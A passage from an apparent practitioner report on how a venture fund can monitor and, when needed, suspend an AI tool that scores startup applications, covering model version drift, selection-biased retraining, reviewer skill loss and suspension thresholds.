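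In Sunkavalli's study, where the pass mark was 600, one strict model failed 56% of all essays when the human grades would have passed them. Adjusting the model's scores with 100 human-graded essays cut that share to 10%, but another 16% of essays then passed when they should have failed. Rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest change took about 100.

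If the tool searches the web, the fund should run the test once with the saved evidence and once with new searches. If scores change in the first run, the cause must be the model or the software around it. The second run tests the whole system, but a score may fall only because the company has since closed. *DealsFlow* needs six minutes of machine time per application. At that rate, scoring the set once takes about ten hours, and nobody has to be present.

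The fund should repeat the test every month in case the vendor changes the tool without announcing it. It should also log the exact version behind each score. The main runs in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used the "latest" version of a model without recording which version that was. After an update, the fund should rescore any applications still waiting, since a 72 from the old version can't be compared directly with a 68 from the new one.

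### Learning only from selected companies

Several of the firms Hellmann and colleagues interviewed use data on their portfolio companies to refine the models that score new applicants. A model refined this way is trained only on data from companies it helped select, so some of its mistakes can become permanent.

Suppose the fund backs nine software companies and one hardware company a year, and each has a 10% chance of success. After three years, there is a 73% chance that none of its three hardware companies will succeed. If the fund retrains its tool on these outcomes, the tool may score hardware so low that the fund stops backing it and never sees a hardware success that would correct the mistake. If the tool had overrated hardware instead, the fund would have backed more of it and seen the failures. Over time, the errors that remain will therefore tend to be unjustified rejections.

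*DealsFlow* contains a limited version of this loop. The software adjusts a probability estimate by up to 0.35, but only if an applicant resembles at least three of the fund's past investments. The adjustment depends on how those companies turned out. If enough close matches failed, an estimate of 0.60 would fall to 0.25. Companies the fund rejected don't count, and the category scores never change. The developers haven't tested whether the adjustment improves predictions.

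A fund can weaken the loop by looking up rejected startups in the company register and the news two or three years later. At three minutes each, 100 lookups take five hours. The comparison is imperfect because those startups didn't receive the fund's money or help, but the lookups give the tool some examples from outside the portfolio. The fund can also run the original version of the tool alongside the retrained one and have a person review the startups that only the original would let through.

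### Whether reviewers lose their skill

This monitoring depends on reviewers who can judge a startup without the tool. Hellmann and colleagues say that many firms are cutting junior analyst posts or leaving them unfilled, although they cite only one interviewee for this. They warn that losing these posts could disrupt the apprenticeship through which investors learn the job. Other firms keep their junior staff and give them more qualitative work and relationship building.

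The interviews describe how jobs changed but didn't test anyone's judgment, so they don't show that AI has made investors less skilled. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study put in less effort when they had a better tool, but that doesn't show that they lost the ability to work without one.

Junior investors will get less practice, however. Funds in the survey by Gompers and colleagues considered about 100 companies for each investment they made, so a fund that makes ten investments a year would consider about 1,000. If a tool forwards only 100 of those, the fund's staff will read a tenth as many decks and see few of the weak ones. It is less clear how much they would have learned from the other 900, since investors rarely find out what happens to companies they reject.

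A fund can test whether its reviewers are losing skill. Before adopting the tool, it has each reviewer, working without AI, check a few old reports containing known errors and score 20 old decks. It repeats the test every year with similar material. If a reviewer finds 8 of 10 errors in the first year and 4 in the third, she needs more practice without the tool, though with only ten errors some of the drop could be luck. Junior investors can practice by scoring the fund's regular sample of rejected startups before they see the tool's scores. This also gives the fund more independent scores to compare with the tool's.

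### When to suspend the tool

The partners should decide in advance what would make them stop using the tool. Once it saves them hours every week, they will be tempted to wait for another month of data. For the fund in these examples, the conditions could be:

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| The vendor can't identify the model version behind a score | Stop automatic rejections until it can |
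| More than 12 of the 100 fixed decks cross the cut-off, twice the usual number | Stop automatic rejections, then reset the cut-off or repeat the backtest |
| 20 reports need more than 40 corrections | Have a person check every claim until the fund finds the cause |
| Reviewers catch fewer than half of the planted errors | Have a second person check each report |
| One group's pass rate halves, and its rejected decks share a scoring error | Stop automatic rejections and rescore the whole group |
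| The fund signs a deal because of a false claim in a report | Suspend the tool and recheck all open deals |

These thresholds are starting points, and each fund should adjust them to the variation it finds in its own tool. If a fund checks five measures every month and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will get about three false alarms a year. It should therefore repeat a surprising measurement before replacing the tool. It can stop automatic rejections immediately, because reading every application takes only about 14 hours a month for a fund that receives 1,000 a year and spends ten minutes on each. The tool can still suggest which applications to read first, unless the fault is in the ranking.

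A partner who didn't choose or build the tool should decide whether to suspend it. Before the fund switches the tool back on, the tool should pass the repeat test, and someone should reconsider the startups it rejected since the last test it passed. That means about 75 startups if the fund tests every month, and could mean 900 if it tests once a year.
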